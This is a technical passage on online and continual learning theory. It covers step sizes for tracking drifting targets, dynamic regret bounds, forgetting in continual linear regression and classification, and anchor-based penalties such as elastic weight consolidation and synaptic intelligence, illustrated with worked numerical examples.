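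A smaller gain is better when noise persists from one example to the next, because the learner can mistake persistent noise for movement of the target. Suppose the correlation between the noise in neighbouring rounds is 0.8, and falls by the same factor for each further round of separation. With a gain of a = 0.1, the noise error rises from 0.053 with independent noise to 0.32, a factor of (1 + 0.72)/(1 − 0.72), or about 6.1.

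The same analysis covers temporal-difference learning. In a problem with one state and no eligibility trace, a step with learning rate η closes only a fraction η(1 − γ) of the gap to the true value, because the target r + γV contains the old estimate V. With γ = 0.99 and η = 1, the effective gain is 0.01, so the critic needs 69 updates to halve the gap. Even a learning rate of 1 can therefore leave the critic far behind a changing policy.

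### Regret against a moving comparator

The results so far assume that noise is random and averages out. Regret bounds make no such assumption. For dynamic regret, the comparator is a sequence of parameter vectors u_1, …, u_T. A low dynamic regret is impossible if the sequence can jump anywhere in every round, so the bounds depend on how much it moves. *Gradient-Variation Regret Bounds for Unconstrained Online Learning* (2026) gives the typical measure, the path length:

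S = Σ‖u_t − u_{t−1}‖

Zinkevich (2003), in *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent*, bounded both kinds of regret for gradient descent. Suppose the losses are convex, no two allowed parameter vectors are further apart than D, and no gradient is longer than G. If a step leaves the allowed set, the learner moves to the nearest point inside it. Expanding the squared distance to u_t after one step gives

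ℓ_t(w_t) − ℓ_t(u_t) ≤ (‖w_t − u_t‖² − ‖w_{t+1} − u_t‖²)/(2η) + ηG²/2

If u never changes, most of the squared distances cancel when the rounds are added up. The static regret is then at most D²/(2η) + ηTG²/2, which equals DG√T when η = D/(G√T).

If u moves, the cancellation is incomplete. Each move from u_t to u_{t+1} changes the squared distance by at most 2D‖u_{t+1} − u_t‖, so the sum becomes

dynamic regret ≤ (D² + 2DS)/(2η) + ηTG²/2

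Zinkevich's bound has the same form with a larger constant on D². As with the tracking error, one part falls as the step size grows and the other rises. They are equal when

η = √(D² + 2DS) / (G√T)

which gives a dynamic regret of at most G√(T(D² + 2DS)).

For example, let D = G = 1 and T = 10,000, and let the comparator jump across the whole allowed range 24 times, so that S = 24. The static step size, which is set for a fixed comparator, is 0.01 and gives a regret bound of 2,500. The balanced step size is 0.07 and gives a bound of 700. According to *Online Learning*, the static step size guarantees that average regret per round vanishes over long streams only if the path length grows more slowly than √T. With the balanced step size, the path length only has to grow more slowly than T.

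Zhang, Lu and Zhou (2018), in *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments*, proved that no algorithm can improve on the balanced bound by more than a constant factor in the worst case. They also warn against using the best parameters for each round as the comparator, since this rewards overfitting. In the random-walk example, the best parameter for a round is y itself, including its noise. This comparator has zero loss but moves by about 1.1 per round even if θ never changes. Its path length over 10,000 rounds is about 11,000, and a step size tuned to that length would make the model copy the noise.

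A thousand moves of 0.01 have a path length of 10 but a sum of squares of only 0.1, so squared changes would seem a better measure of slow drift. Khodadadian's bound uses them, but it relies on observations that show how far away the target is. *An Equivalence Between Static and Dynamic Regret Minimization* (Jacobsen and Orabona, 2024) proves that the corresponding regret bound, √T times the square root of the summed squares, is impossible in general for linear losses. The gradient of a linear loss is the same everywhere, so it gives a direction but not the distance to the target. The paper also proves a bound that depends on squared changes in a smoothed version of the comparator sequence.

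Giving all past data equal weight can also lead to high regret. Jacobsen and Cutkosky consider one parameter between −1 and 1 and a linear loss whose gradient is +1 for the first half of a stream of T rounds and −1 for the second. Many algorithms choose their parameter from the sum of all past gradients. That sum never becomes negative, so the parameter stays at or below zero, and the regret against a comparator that switches once from −1 to 1 is at least T/2. Gradient descent with η = 0.1, starting from zero, moves from −1 to 1 in the 20 rounds after the switch. Its total regret is 26.5, however long the two halves are.

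### When nobody knows how far the target will move

The balanced step size depends on S, which the learner cannot know in advance. Zhang, Lu and Zhou address this by running several copies of gradient descent at once, each with twice the step size of the one before. The learner uses a weighted average of their parameters. After each round, it multiplies each copy's weight by e^(−α × loss), where α is a positive constant, so copies with lower losses count for more in the average. For 10,000 rounds, eight copies are enough. In the example with S = 24, the guarantee is about 1,190, compared with 700 for a learner that knew S and 2,500 for the static step size.

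An improved version needs only one gradient per round, which all the copies share, but it still has to store eight sets of parameters. The guarantee also depends on convexity, which ensures that the loss of the averaged parameters is no higher than the average loss of the copies. This may not hold when averaging the parameters of eight neural networks, because their loss is not convex.

*Minimizing Dynamic Regret and Adaptive Regret Simultaneously* (2020) adds copies that run for limited intervals of different lengths. A copy that runs for n rounds uses the step size D/(G√n), so short-lived copies take long steps, and each copy can start from the parameters of the previous one of the same length. The added copies keep static regret low on every interval of the stream and dynamic regret low on the whole stream. The learner therefore still has large step sizes available when the target suddenly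 moves after a long quiet period.

Khodadadian applies the same idea to tracking with noise. For 10,000 rounds, the method runs 15 trackers with gains of 1, ½, ¼ and so on, and its total error exceeds the best tracker's by at most about 22B², where B bounds the size of the target. This guarantee requires an additional, unbiased observation of the target in every round, used only to score the trackers. Khodadadian notes that Baby and Wang had already adapted to unknown drift in one-dimensional forecasting without this extra data, though their method requires the noise level and the length of the stream as inputs.

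### When the losses change slowly

Another way to measure change is to look at the losses themselves. Campolongo and Orabona use the temporal variability

V = Σ max_w (ℓ_t(w) − ℓ_{t−1}(w))

where the sum runs from the second round to the last and the maximum covers all allowed parameters. It adds up the largest increase in the loss from each round to the next.

Their static-regret bound for implicit updates follows from a split that *The Interplay Between Stability and Regret in Online Learning* (Saha, Jain and Tewari) applies to online algorithms in general. It divides static regret into two parts. The first, forward regret, is what the regret would be if the learner could update on each example before its loss counted. The second is the extra loss from updating one step late, which is at most the total distance the parameters move times the steepest slope of the losses. A learner that never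 moves has no extra loss from lateness, but its forward regret can grow with every round.

For implicit steps with a constant η, the forward regret is at most ‖u − w_1‖²/(2η). The cost of lateness is the sum of ℓ_t(w_t) − ℓ_t(w_{t+1}). Pairing each round's loss at w_t with the previous round's loss at the same point gives

regret ≤ ‖u − w_1‖²/(2η) + ℓ_1(w_1) − ℓ_T(w_{T+1}) + V

This bound is of order V + 1 and has no term that penalises a large η. But the comparator u is fixed, so the bound does not guarantee that the learner follows a moving target. The mistake bounds for passive-aggressive updates also assume a fixed comparator.

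In Campolongo and Orabona's own experiment, the loss in round t was ¼(w − y_t)², and y_t rose smoothly from about 0 to 31 over 2,000 rounds. The parameter was restricted to a range of width 150, which makes V about 1,400. The best fixed parameter has a total loss of about 40,000, while a learner that always copied the last y would have a total loss below 1. That learner's static regret would be about −40,000, so a static regret bound of order V + 1 does not explain why learners that track the target closely do well here.

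In this experiment, implicit steps with a learning rate of 1/√t did no better than explicit ones, because both rates shrank while the target kept moving. Campolongo and Orabona's adaptive method, AdaImplicit, had a much lower loss. It multiplies the distance penalty by λ, which starts at zero, and after each round adds to λ an amount proportional to

ℓ_t(w_t) − ℓ_t(w_{t+1}) − λ‖w_{t+1} − w_t‖²/2

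This is the drop in loss from the step minus the penalty for the movement. When the loss functions hardly change, the drops are small, λ stays small and the learner keeps taking nearly full steps. AdaImplicit also has regret of order V + 1 without knowing V in advance, and no deterministic algorithm can guarantee regret below V in general.

But λ never decreases, so after a period of noisy examples or one large jump, AdaImplicit takes shorter steps for the rest of the stream, even if the target later moves quickly.

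## Setting the limit when earlier tasks must be kept

When a learner will be retested on everything it has seen, each update must also preserve what earlier ones achieved, whereas a learner that only has to track a moving target can discard outdated examples. Linear models allow exact answers here too. In most of this work, the stream consists of tasks, each with its own small data set, and the learner makes one large update per task. The ordinary online case has one example per task.

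### Forgetting as a formula

Let w_t be the parameters just after the learner has finished the task in round t, and L_t the loss on that task. After T tasks, Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), in *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*, define forgetting as the average increase in the loss on tasks already learned:

F(T) = (1/T) Σ (L_t(w_T) − L_t(w_t))

If the learner fits every task perfectly when it arrives, the second term is zero, so forgetting is the final model's average loss on the old tasks. In the two-parameter example with A and B, fitting A and then B leaves an error of 2 on A. The loss on A is ½ × 2² = 2, so F(2) = 1. After another round of A and B, F(4) = ¼.

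*How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (2022) defines forgetting under a given order of tasks as catastrophic if its worst case, over all collections of tasks that one model could fit together, does not shrink to zero as learning continues.

The formula can give negative forgetting for a learner with a limit, because the learner may leave a task half learned and a later, similar task may then reduce the loss on it. *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (Levinstein, Attia and colleagues, 2025) therefore drops the second term and uses the average loss on the tasks seen so far.

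### Fitting each task fully is a projection

Most of the theory assumes joint realisability, which means that one parameter vector u fits every task exactly. If the learner also trains on each task without any penalty until the loss is zero, gradient descent on a linear model ends at the parameters nearest to where it started that fit the task. With one example per task, this is the normalised step with μ = 1, which Stefan Kaczmarz published in 1937 for solving systems of linear equations.

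Because the learner moves to the nearest point of a flat set that contains u, Pythagoras' theorem gives

‖w_t − u‖² = ‖w_{t−1} − u‖² − ‖w_t − w_{t−1}‖²

The parameters u that fit both A and B are (3, −1). The squared distance from the model's parameters to u is 10 at the start, 8 after fitting A and 4 after fitting B. The step on B raised the error on A from 0 to 2 but also brought the model closer to u.

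Classification leads to the same picture by way of a penalty. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data*, studied a learner that minimises, on each task,

Σ e^(−y(w·x)) + (λ/2)‖w − w_{t−1}‖²

and let λ shrink towards zero. The exponential loss never quite reaches zero, so a weaker penalty lets the parameters grow longer, roughly in proportion to ln(1/λ). Their direction settles down, however. It approaches the direction of a simpler learner that moves, on each task, to the nearest parameters with a margin of at least 1 on every example in the task. If each task has one example, that learner is the passive-aggressive (PA) algorithm. Even a vanishing penalty therefore matters, because many parameter vectors fit the task and the penalty selects the one closest to the previous parameters.

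### A shared solution and a bad order

These projections never move the learner further from the set of parameters that fit every task, but they may hardly bring it closer. Evron and colleagues built a stream that demonstrates this. Its inputs have length 1, are spaced evenly around a horizontal circle at height 0.1, and all have the label +1. The vector (0, 0, 10) has a margin of exactly 1 on all of them. PA learns 1,000 of these tasks in order, going once around the circle. Each input is very close to the last, so no step after the first task is longer than 0.04, and the squared losses on arrival add up to about 1.5 over the whole stream. Yet the final parameters have a margin of about −5.7 on a task from roughly a quarter of the way around, which is a squared hinge loss of about 45.

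The steps were already tiny, so a per-step limit would not have helped. The learner also predicted nearly every new example well, so measuring regret would not have revealed the problem.

Repetition cures this kind of forgetting. If a fixed set of M tasks keeps returning in random order, Evron and colleagues prove that the expected worst forgetting is at most

‖u‖²R² × e^(−T/(4M‖u‖²R²))

where R is the length of the longest input and u the shortest vector that fits everything. The decay can be slow. With 10 tasks and ‖u‖R = 10, the bound falls by a factor of e for every 4,000 tasks learned. Random order can also be enough without repetition. In regression, the 2025 analysis by Evron and colleagues covers streams in which each task appears once, and forgetting still goes to zero as the number of tasks grows.

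### A penalty on distance from the last parameters

Levinstein and colleagues asked how much a penalty improves the guarantee in regression, with tasks drawn at random and one u that fits them all. On each task the learner minimises

½‖Xw − y‖² + (λ_t/2)‖w − w_{t−1}‖²

where the rows of X are the task's inputs and y holds the answers. This is the proximal update with η = 1/λ_t, applied to a whole task. R now stands for the largest factor by which any task's X can stretch a vector, which for a single example is the length of its input.

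Their proof shows that solving a whole task is equivalent to taking one gradient step. With a single input x, the penalised solution multiplies the error by λ/(‖x‖² + λ). With many inputs, the same happens separately along each of several perpendicular directions. Along a direction that X stretches by a factor s, the learner closes a fraction s²/(s² + λ) of the gap to the task's solution. A gradient step with learning rate 1 does the same on a quadratic loss that has its minimum at the task's solution and a curvature of s²/(s² + λ) in that direction. Learning the whole stream of tasks is therefore stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on these substitute losses, with one step per task.

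A heavier penalty makes the bound on the substitute loss shrink faster, but it weakens the conversion back to the true loss. Without a penalty, every curvature is 1 and each step goes straight to the minimum of the current step's substitute loss, which is the hardest case for the theory of SGD. Let c = R²/(R² + λ) be the largest curvature. After T steps, the bound on the substitute loss shrinks as T to the power −(1 − c(1 − c/4)). The exponent is −¼ when c = 1 and close to −1 when c is small. But the true loss can be up to R² + λ times the substitute loss. Setting λ = R²(ln T − 1) makes c = 1/ln T. The substitute loss bound is then within a factor of e of 1/T, and converting to the true loss multiplies it by R² ln T, which gives a bound of order ln T/T.

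To remove the logarithm, they let the penalty grow during the stream:

λ_t = (13/3)R² × (T + 1)/(T − t + 2)

For 1,000 tasks, λ starts at 4.3R², is about 8.6R² halfway through and ends at about 2,170R². Along the strongest direction, the learner closes 19% of the gap on the first task and 0.05% on the last. The parameters can move a long way on early tasks, when there is most to learn, and the last few tasks can hardly worsen the result. This schedule gives a bound of order 1/T.

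In the worst case, no method can make the average loss over all tasks fall faster than order 1/T. Suppose there are T different tasks and the learner sees T random draws from them. Each task has about a 37% chance of never appearing, and the learner cannot know the answer to a task it hasn't seen, so about a third of the tasks keep their loss. If the total loss over all tasks is bounded, the average is then of order 1/T.

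The schedule requires knowing R and the length of the stream in advance. Training for a set number of gradient steps on each task can replace the penalty and has the same guarantees. The number of steps then decreases on later tasks, instead of λ increasing.

Increasing the penalty from task to task is not always safe. Evron and colleagues studied classification with a vanishing penalty, using strengths of λ, λ^p, λ^(p²) and so on for successive tasks. The parameters' length scales with ln(1/λ), so p = 2 doubles the natural length on each task, which has the same effect as halving the old parameters before each projection. With two alternating tasks, the learner can end up 9.7 units from the nearest vector that solves both, when the shortest such vector has length 10. With p below 1, the penalty grows and the old parameters are scaled up, so the learner can move further from its start than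 a constant penalty would allow. These schedules change far faster than the one for regression, and constant-factor differences between strengths have no effect as the penalty vanishes.

### Does the learner need the penalty?

The 1/T^(1/4) bound for learning without a penalty was the best anyone had proved, and Levinstein and colleagues left open whether it could be improved. Within about a year, *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2025) improved it to 1/√T. Dereziński and Dong (2026) reached 1/T^(3/4) in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size*, then proved the optimal 1/T in *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* (2026).

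Schliserman and Koren (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, gave a simpler proof that covers more step sizes. They compare the learner with a copy that skipped some of its updates. Because the tasks come in random order, the copy behaves like the learner at an earlier time. The learner and the copy then take steps on the same tasks, which can only bring them closer together, so the learner's progress cannot fluctuate much from one time to the next.

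The table compares the bounds on average loss after 1,000 tasks. The first column of numbers leaves out all constants. The second includes them, in units of ‖u‖²R², for a learner that starts at zero.

| Method | Order of the bound | Without constants | With constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, 2025 bound | 1/T^(1/4) | 0.178 | 0.24 |
| Fixed penalty | ln T/T | 0.0069 | 0.035 |
| Increasing penalty | 1/T | 0.001 | 0.020 |
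| No penalty, October 2026 bound | 1/T | 0.001 | 0.0045 |

All four are worst-case upper bounds, so a smaller bound does not prove that a method does better on any given stream. The loss before any learning is at most 0.5 in these units, so the bound for the increasing penalty is informative only after about 40 tasks. Still, there is little case left for a penalty when one solution fits all the tasks, the answers contain no noise and the order is random, because fitting each new task completely then has at least as good a guarantee as any of the methods that limit movement.

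When there is noise, however, Schliserman and Koren's bound for general convex losses has an extra term proportional to η times the noise. With a constant step size, this term does not shrink no matter how long the stream is.

### Tasks scattered around a mean

Karpel and Soudry (2026), in *Optimal Explicit and Implicit Regularization Strengths in High-Dimensional Continual Linear Regression*, dropped the assumption that one set of parameters solves every task exactly. Each task has its own best parameters, drawn at random around a common mean, and its answers contain noise. The learner takes N gradient steps of size γ on each task and is scored by the average squared distance between its parameters and each task's best parameters. They prove that the best fixed γ falls as ln T/(NT).

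A model with one parameter gives the same rule. Suppose that task t has the best value θ_t, which scatters around m with variance s², and that the learner starts a distance D from m and updates w ← w + a(θ_t − w). For small a, its expected squared distance from m after T tasks is about

D²e^(−2aT) + as²/2

The first term is what remains of the starting error, and the second comes from following the scatter of the latest tasks. Setting the slope to zero gives

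a = ln(4TD²/s²)/(2T)

The learner must move far enough in total to reach the mean, which requires aT to grow slowly with T. Increasing a further only adds noise. With D = s = 1 and T = 1,000, the best a is 0.0041, which gives an expected squared error of 0.0023. The running average, whose gain shrinks as 1/t, would reduce the error to 0.001, but it fails when the mean moves.

Karpel and Soudry suggest tuning the step size on a short stream and scaling it up. From 10 tasks to 1,000, the factor is

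(10 × ln 1,000)/(1,000 × ln 10) = 0.03

In the one-parameter model, the exact best value at T = 10 is about 0.167, so the true factor is nearer 0.025 than 0.03. Using 0.03 raises the error at T = 1,000 by only about 10%. The rule is useful because the limit that works best in a short trial is far too loose for a long run.

A penalty follows the inverse of this rule. Karpel, Moroshko and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal L2 Regularization in High-dimensional Continual Linear Regression*, found that the best fixed λ grows as T/ln T. Karpel and Soudry show that a well-chosen number of gradient steps, which take little compute, matches the tuned penalty almost exactly. When they remove both the noise and the scatter, the best number of steps per task is infinite, so the learner should fit every task completely. This agrees with the latest bounds for learning without a penalty.

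They checked the rule on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with a linear model and with a small network that had one hidden layer of 200 units. A trained teacher network, with the same architecture except for its output, supplied the answers, which separated the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and they added noise. In some runs they also perturbed the teacher's weights for each task. The learner took ten gradient steps per task. The best step size again fell as ln T/T, with or without the perturbed weights. The tasks were variations on one problem, as the theorem requires, so the test doesn't show whether the rule holds for a network that learns digits and then, say, speech.

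### Tasks that change periodically

The rule fails if the best parameters do not scatter around one mean. Karpel and Soudry consider best parameters that follow A + sin(2πft)B, where f is the frequency and A and B are fixed vectors. A step size that shrank towards zero would leave the learner at the midpoint A, which is a distance ‖B‖ from the best parameters at the extremes of the cycle, however long the stream. In their calculations, the best step size did not shrink to zero as T grew.

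Part of this result comes from a change in the score, which measured error only on tasks from the same phase of the cycle as the latest one. To do well on this score, a learner must fit the current phase, so its step size has to balance noise against lag, as in tracking. An average over all phases would have favoured the midpoint, which a learner can reach with a shrinking step.

### When an equal penalty on every parameter fails

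The penalties so far treat all parameters alike, which works badly if only a few of them need to change. Suppose a model starts at (0, 0), the right parameters are (1, 0), and the first task has one noise-free example with input (1, 1) and answer 1. By symmetry, an equal penalty changes both parameters by the same amount, so the closest the model can get to the right parameters is (½, ½), a squared distance of 0.5. If the penalty on the second parameter is 99 times as heavy as on the first, and both are very weak, the model reaches (0.99, 0.01) and the squared distance is 0.0002.

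Karpel and Soudry prove that this gap has no upper limit when the change is sparse and the task has fewer examples than parameters. They also show that an equal penalty is the best of its kind only if every parameter has to move equally far. On MNIST images, with artificial answers that depended on 100 randomly chosen pixels, a tuned unequal penalty clearly beat the best equal one. *Continual Classification Beyond the Kernel Regime* (2026) reports that an equal penalty is nearly optimal in classification too, but that this penalty does not exploit sparsity because it penalizes the square of each change.

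The researchers derived the unequal penalty in the MNIST test from a formula that contains the right answer. A real learner has to guess which parameters will need to change, and Fisher-weighted penalties are one way to do that. In several empirical comparisons that Karpel and Soudry cited, an equal penalty did about as well.

### What decaying step sizes do to a network

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability*, bound forgetting without assuming a linear model. Their main tool for the training loss is an inequality for smooth functions. If the gradient of an old task's loss L_old changes by at most β per unit of distance, a step −ηg on new data gives

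L_old(w − ηg) ≤ L_old(w) − η∇L_old(w)·g + ½βη²‖g‖²

Summing this over all later steps gives two totals. The first is the interference formula accumulated over the stream, which measures how well the gradients of the old and new tasks agree. The second grows with the squares of the step sizes and is always harmful.

The table compares a constant step size c with two that decay as c/(number of steps so far). One restarts the count at each new task and the other never does. The table gives the harmful total for the first of 10 tasks with 100 steps each, in units of ½βc²G², where G is the largest possible gradient. The last column gives the sum of the step sizes within the tenth task, as a multiple of c.

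| Step size | Harm to task 1 | Total step size in task 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 900 | 100 |
| Decays, restarts with each task | 17.9 | 5.2 |
| Decays throughout | 0.009 | 0.1 |

Continuous decay has by far the best bound on forgetting, but it leaves the tenth task with a fiftieth of the movement that a restart would allow. The bound covers only the loss on old tasks, so a learner that stopped updating its parameters after the first task would have a perfect bound. In a test on ten groups of image classes, the measured agreement between gradients closely tracked the actual change in the old tasks' loss only under continuous decay, where the steps were smallest.

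A network can also keep forgetting small without a penalty on how far its parameters move, if it is wide enough, sees enough examples and stops training on each task early. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (Taheri, Ghosh and Mazumdar, 2026) proves this for a network with one hidden layer that learns unrelated classification tasks in turn, and finds that none of the three conditions is enough on its own. The guarantee requires about d²K examples and d² gradient steps per task and a width of order d⁸K⁴, where d is the number of inputs and K the number of tasks. For 10 inputs and 2 tasks, that is a width of 1.6 billion units, ignoring constants. In the regime the paper studies, the network behaves almost like a linear model, and adding the penalty has the same effect as rescaling the step size, so it gives no extra protection against forgetting.

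### When tasks contradict each other

The conflict between keeping and adapting depends on whether the tasks share a solution. If they do, the conflict is temporary, as with A and B, because a learner that fits each new task perfectly also forgets less and less when the tasks come in random order.

If the tasks do not share a solution, no limit removes the conflict. In the earlier one-parameter stream, the answer is 0 in the first half (task 1) and 1 in the second (task 2). A learner that has fitted task 1 and then closes a fraction a of the gap to task 2 has a loss of ½a² on task 1 and ½(1 − a)² on task 2. These losses are 0.005 and 0.405 when a = 0.1, 0.125 each when a = ½, and 0.5 and 0 when a = 1. Their sum is never below 0.25, so the limit can change how the loss is split between the tasks but cannot eliminate it. Tasks scattered around a mean are a milder version of this case, and the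 best available answer for them is a compromise.

*Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) measures how dissimilar two tasks are by the squared distance between their best parameters, and its bounds on forgetting grow with that distance. The measure works best if each task has only one solution. When there are more parameters than examples, each task has many solutions, and a large distance between a solution of one task and a solution of the other does not prove that the tasks conflict. For tasks A and B, the solutions nearest to zero are (1, 1) and (3, 0), which are more than two units apart, yet (3, −1) solves both tasks.

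Whether tasks contradict each other also depends on the model. If the one-parameter learner, whose input is always 1, receives a second input that is 0 during task 1 and 1 during task 2, the parameters (0, 1) fit both tasks exactly. Evron and colleagues defend joint realisability with a similar argument, that networks with far more parameters than examples can often fit every task at once. But the extra input must also be available at test time. Without it, the model has to give the same answer to a question whichever task it comes from.

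## Choosing the point from which movement is measured

Most of the limits so far measure each update from the parameters just before it, so small steps in the same direction can add up to a large displacement. An anchor is a reference point that stays fixed while the learner trains, and a penalty on distance from it bounds the total displacement.

Let w* be the anchor, and suppose the learner takes gradient steps on the new loss plus (λ/2)‖w − w*‖². Each step is

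w ← w − η(g + λ(w − w*))

so the displacement d = w − w* becomes (1 − ηλ)d − ηg. If no gradient is longer than G and ηλ is at most 1, a displacement that starts at zero can never exceed G/λ, because (1 − ηλ)G/λ + ηG = G/λ. With G = 1, η = 0.01 and λ = 10, the parameters stay within 0.1 of the anchor however long the stream is.

This bound also limits how far the learner can adapt. With the one-parameter loss ½(w − y)² and an anchor at 0, the learner settles at y/(1 + λ). For λ = 1 that is halfway to y, and more examples do not bring it closer. A per-step limit delays adaptation, whereas an anchor can permanently keep the learner from adapting fully. How much adaptation is lost depends on which parameters the penalty holds in place and when the anchor moves.

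### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, derived a penalty of this kind from Bayes' rule and named it elastic weight consolidation (EWC). Let D_A be the data of the old task and D_B the data of the new one. If the two are independent given the parameters, then

ln p(w | D_A, D_B) = ln p(D_B | w) + ln p(w | D_A) − ln p(D_B)

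The first term on the right is minus the loss on the new task, and the last does not depend on w. The middle term contains everything the old data contribute, so a learner with the exact term would no longer need the old data.

For a neural network the middle term has no usable formula, so EWC approximates it near w_A, the parameters at the end of the old task. The slope there is about zero, which leaves a quadratic. Its curvature is roughly the number of old examples times the Fisher information matrix F, computed on the old data. EWC keeps only the diagonal entries F_i of this matrix and minimises

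L_B(w) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (w_i − w_A,i)²

Bayes' rule would determine λ from the number of old examples, but in practice researchers choose λ to set how much the old task matters compared with the new one.

Because half of dᵀFd approximates a KL divergence, the penalty discourages changes in the model's output probabilities on the old inputs. *Trust Region Continual Learning as an Implicit Meta-Learner* (Wang, Gupta and MacLellan, 2026) writes the same rule as a trust region, minimising L_B while keeping (w − w_A)ᵀF(w − w_A) at or below some δ. The weight λ acts as the Lagrange multiplier, as it did for the proximal step and the fixed radius. The region is an ellipsoid, narrower in directions where the old task is more sensitive to parameter changes.

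Suppose the old task has the loss ½(100w₁² + w₂²), so its sensitivities are F₁ = 100 and F₂ = 1 and the anchor is the origin. The new task has the loss ½((w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 1)²), which is lowest at (1, 1). With λ = 1, the sum of the new loss and the penalty is lowest at w_i = 1/(1 + F_i). The table compares EWC with penalties that treat both parameters alike.

| Penalty | Parameters | Distance from anchor | Old-task loss | New-task loss |
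|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 50.5 | 0 |
| EWC, λ = 1 | (0.01, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| Equal, with the same new-task loss as EWC | (0.22, 0.22) | 0.31 | 2.35 | 0.62 |
| Equal, with the same old-task loss as EWC | (0.05, 0.05) | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.90 |

EWC moves the parameters further than the equal penalty in the third row but does about one-eighteenth as much damage, because nearly all its movement is in the parameter that the old task hardly uses.

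This works so well because each sensitivity belongs to a single parameter, which is not the case in the earlier example with A and B. After fitting A, whose input is (1, 1), the parameters are (1, 1), and the full Fisher penalty is proportional to (d₁ + d₂)², where d₁ and d₂ are the changes in the two parameters. A move of (2, −2) has zero penalty, so at any λ the learner reaches (3, −1), which fits both examples. The diagonal penalty is instead proportional to d₁² + d₂². With λ = 1, the learner stops at (2, 1) and is wrong by 1 on both examples, as it was with the half step.

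### EWC on digits and Atari games

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first trained a network on a series of tasks made from MNIST digits, each with its own fixed shuffling of the pixels. With plain gradient descent, the network quickly forgot the first task. Penalizing changes to every weight equally reduced the forgetting but kept the network from learning the second task properly. With EWC, the network learned the second task well and retained the first.

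They then trained one agent on sets of ten Atari games, returning to each game several times in random order. Each game added at most one point to the total score, for play at human level or better. Without EWC the total stayed below one because the agent never learned to play more than one game at a time, but with EWC it learned several. The agent also had a module that worked out which game it was playing, a separate replay buffer for each game, and a few parameters specific to each game. The penalty protected a game only after the agent had played 20 million frames of it. EWC clearly reduced forgetting under these conditions, but the experiment is not evidence that an anchor alone would have been enough.

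### One anchor or many

When a learner trains on a third task, the original form of EWC adds a separate penalty for each of the two earlier tasks. Each penalty has its own anchor and Fisher values, so storage grows with the number of tasks. *Progress & Compress* (Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues, 2018) adopted online EWC, which needs less storage because it keeps only the latest parameters as the anchor and a running total of the Fisher values.

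An example with a single parameter w shows the difference between keeping a separate anchor for each task and keeping one anchor at the latest parameters. Let task 1 have the loss ½w² and task 2 the loss ½(w − 2)². The learner is at 0 after task 1 and, with λ = 1, at 1 after task 2. During task 3, separate anchors at 0 and 1 would pull the parameter towards ½, but the sum of the old losses, (w − 1)² + 1, is lowest at 1. The separate anchors count task 1 twice, because its penalty had already pulled the second anchor from 2 to 1. Online EWC uses the single penalty (w − 1)², centered on the latest parameters, which equals the sum of the old losses up to a constant.

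That match holds for quadratic losses, but in a network the Fisher values describe a region of parameter space that the learner has since left, and recomputing them would require the old data. Schwarz and colleagues warn that moving the anchor makes a network remember older tasks less well, because no term keeps it near the older solutions.

Online EWC can also discount old tasks on purpose. After each task, the total becomes

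F_total ← γF_total + F_new

and the next task's penalty uses γF_total. This is the same recursion as the forgetting factor used for tracking, with tasks in place of examples. With γ below 1 the penalty levels off, and with γ = 1 it keeps growing. If every task has sensitivity 1 and λ = 1, a learner with γ = 1 closes only about 1% of the gap to a new task's best value after 100 tasks.

This stiffening is a known fault. *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* (2025), an overview of the field, notes that EWC's penalties are very prone to over-constraining a network, which then struggles with new tasks. Schwarz and colleagues consider controlled forgetting necessary in a network of fixed size. γ = 1 is still a reasonable choice if the goal is to keep everything, and *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) uses it. The same paper rescales each task's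 Fisher values to the average of the first task's, so that a task doesn't get more protection just because its raw values are large. Schwarz and colleagues had normalised Fisher values for a similar reason, because nearly deterministic policies had larger ones.

### Streams without marked tasks

Online EWC needs to know when a task ends, because EWC measures sensitivity in a separate pass over the data after training on that task. It does not need to know which task is running. Schwarz and colleagues suggest detecting the end of a task from simple statistics, such as a change in the rewards.

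Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, avoid the separate pass by measuring importance at every step. When a parameter changes by Δw_i and its gradient is g_i, it lowers the loss by about −g_iΔw_i. Adding these amounts over a task gives the parameter's total contribution ω_i. Its importance is

Ω_i = ω_i / (D_i² + ξ)

where D_i is the net distance the parameter moved during the task and ξ is a small constant. The penalty is cΣΩ_i(w_i − w*_i)², with Ω summed over past tasks.

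Dividing by D_i² makes the penalty equal to the old loss when that loss is quadratic and c = 1. If the old loss is ½hw² and the parameter moves from D to 0 in small steps, the loss falls by ½hD², so Ω is h/2 and the penalty is ½hw². In real training, gradient noise inflates ω, so c usually has to be below 1.

The formula does not protect a parameter that never moved. In the two-parameter example, suppose the first parameter had started the old task at 0, already its best value. Its contribution and its importance would both be zero, despite its sensitivity of 100. The new task would move it to 1 and raise the old loss above 50. Fisher values measured at the end of the task do not have this problem.

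Synaptic intelligence still updates its anchor and its importance totals only when a task ends. *Free-Energy-Gated Plasticity for Real-Time Online Motor Learning in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) tests a version for a stream with no task boundaries. This version recomputes importance after every update, dividing a running total of the contributions by a running total of the squared steps. Its only anchor is the initial parameters.

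Both changes weaken the method. An anchor at initialisation pulls the network towards its state before it learned anything from the stream. If every update is a plain gradient step, each one adds ηg² to the first total and η²g² to the second. The ratio of the first total to the second is then about 1/η for every parameter, so the penalty weights all parameters about equally.

The table compares the four rules. Its entries for the original versions of EWC and synaptic intelligence follow *Sequential Learning in the Dense Associative Memory* (2024), which ranks EWC above synaptic intelligence in how much information each method retains about each old task.

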